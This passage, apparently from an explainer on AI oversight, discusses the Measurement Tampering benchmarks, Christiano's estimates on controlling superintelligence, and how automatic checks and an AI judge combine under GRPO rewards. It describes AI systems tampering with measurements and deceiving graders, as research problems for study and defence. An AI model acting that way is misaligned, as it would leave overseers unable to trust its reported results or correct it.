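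Using several measurements makes tampering harder, though a capable system could manipulate them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text-based datasets for studying this. In each example, several measurements indicate whether something happened. The task is to tell real successes from tampering when every measurement is positive, using what a model has learned about how the measurements are produced. This is a measurable version of the SmartVault problem, with sensors in place of the people who watched the video. The paper's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance.

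Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and described the SmartVault, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his position in a November interview. Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders (the people or programs that assign rewards) will help for the next few model generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI.

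The next few generations may pass quickly. In the same interview, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. His estimate doesn't cover how well several approaches would work together. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. If all three failed whenever the system could deceive its graders, that chance would stay near 40%.

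### Which parts of a complex task the checks cover

In the bus report, automatic checks and real outcomes can take over some judgements from evaluators, but each check also depends on a decision that people have to make:

| Part of the report | Possible check | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost table | Recalculate the totals | Which costs belong in it |
| Prices and quotations | Compare them with the cited pages | Whether the source suits the question |
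| Fifteen-year forecast | Compare it with the bills, years later | What else could explain a difference |
| Completeness | None | Which missing facts would change the decision |
| Recommendation | None | How much cost matters against reliability or clean air |

The first two checks would catch many errors that a tired evaluator misses. If the developer requires each battery price to include its year, a program can even reject a price from the wrong year. But a person has to think of that requirement first, usually because someone has already noticed the error.

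A developer who wants one reward for the whole report has to combine the checks with verdicts from humans or an AI judge. Suppose the checks are worth 9 points out of 10 and a judge's opinion of the rest is worth 1. Early in training, the checks account for most of the differences between reports' scores. Later, all eight reports in a group may pass every check, with the judge giving four of them 0.2 and the other four 0.8. GRPO rescales their totals of 9.2 and 9.8 to −1 and +1, the same values it would give if four reports had scored 0 and four had scored 10. Once the model reliably passes the checks, further training depends entirely on the judge's opinion, including its mistakes, even though the judge's score is only a tenth of the total.
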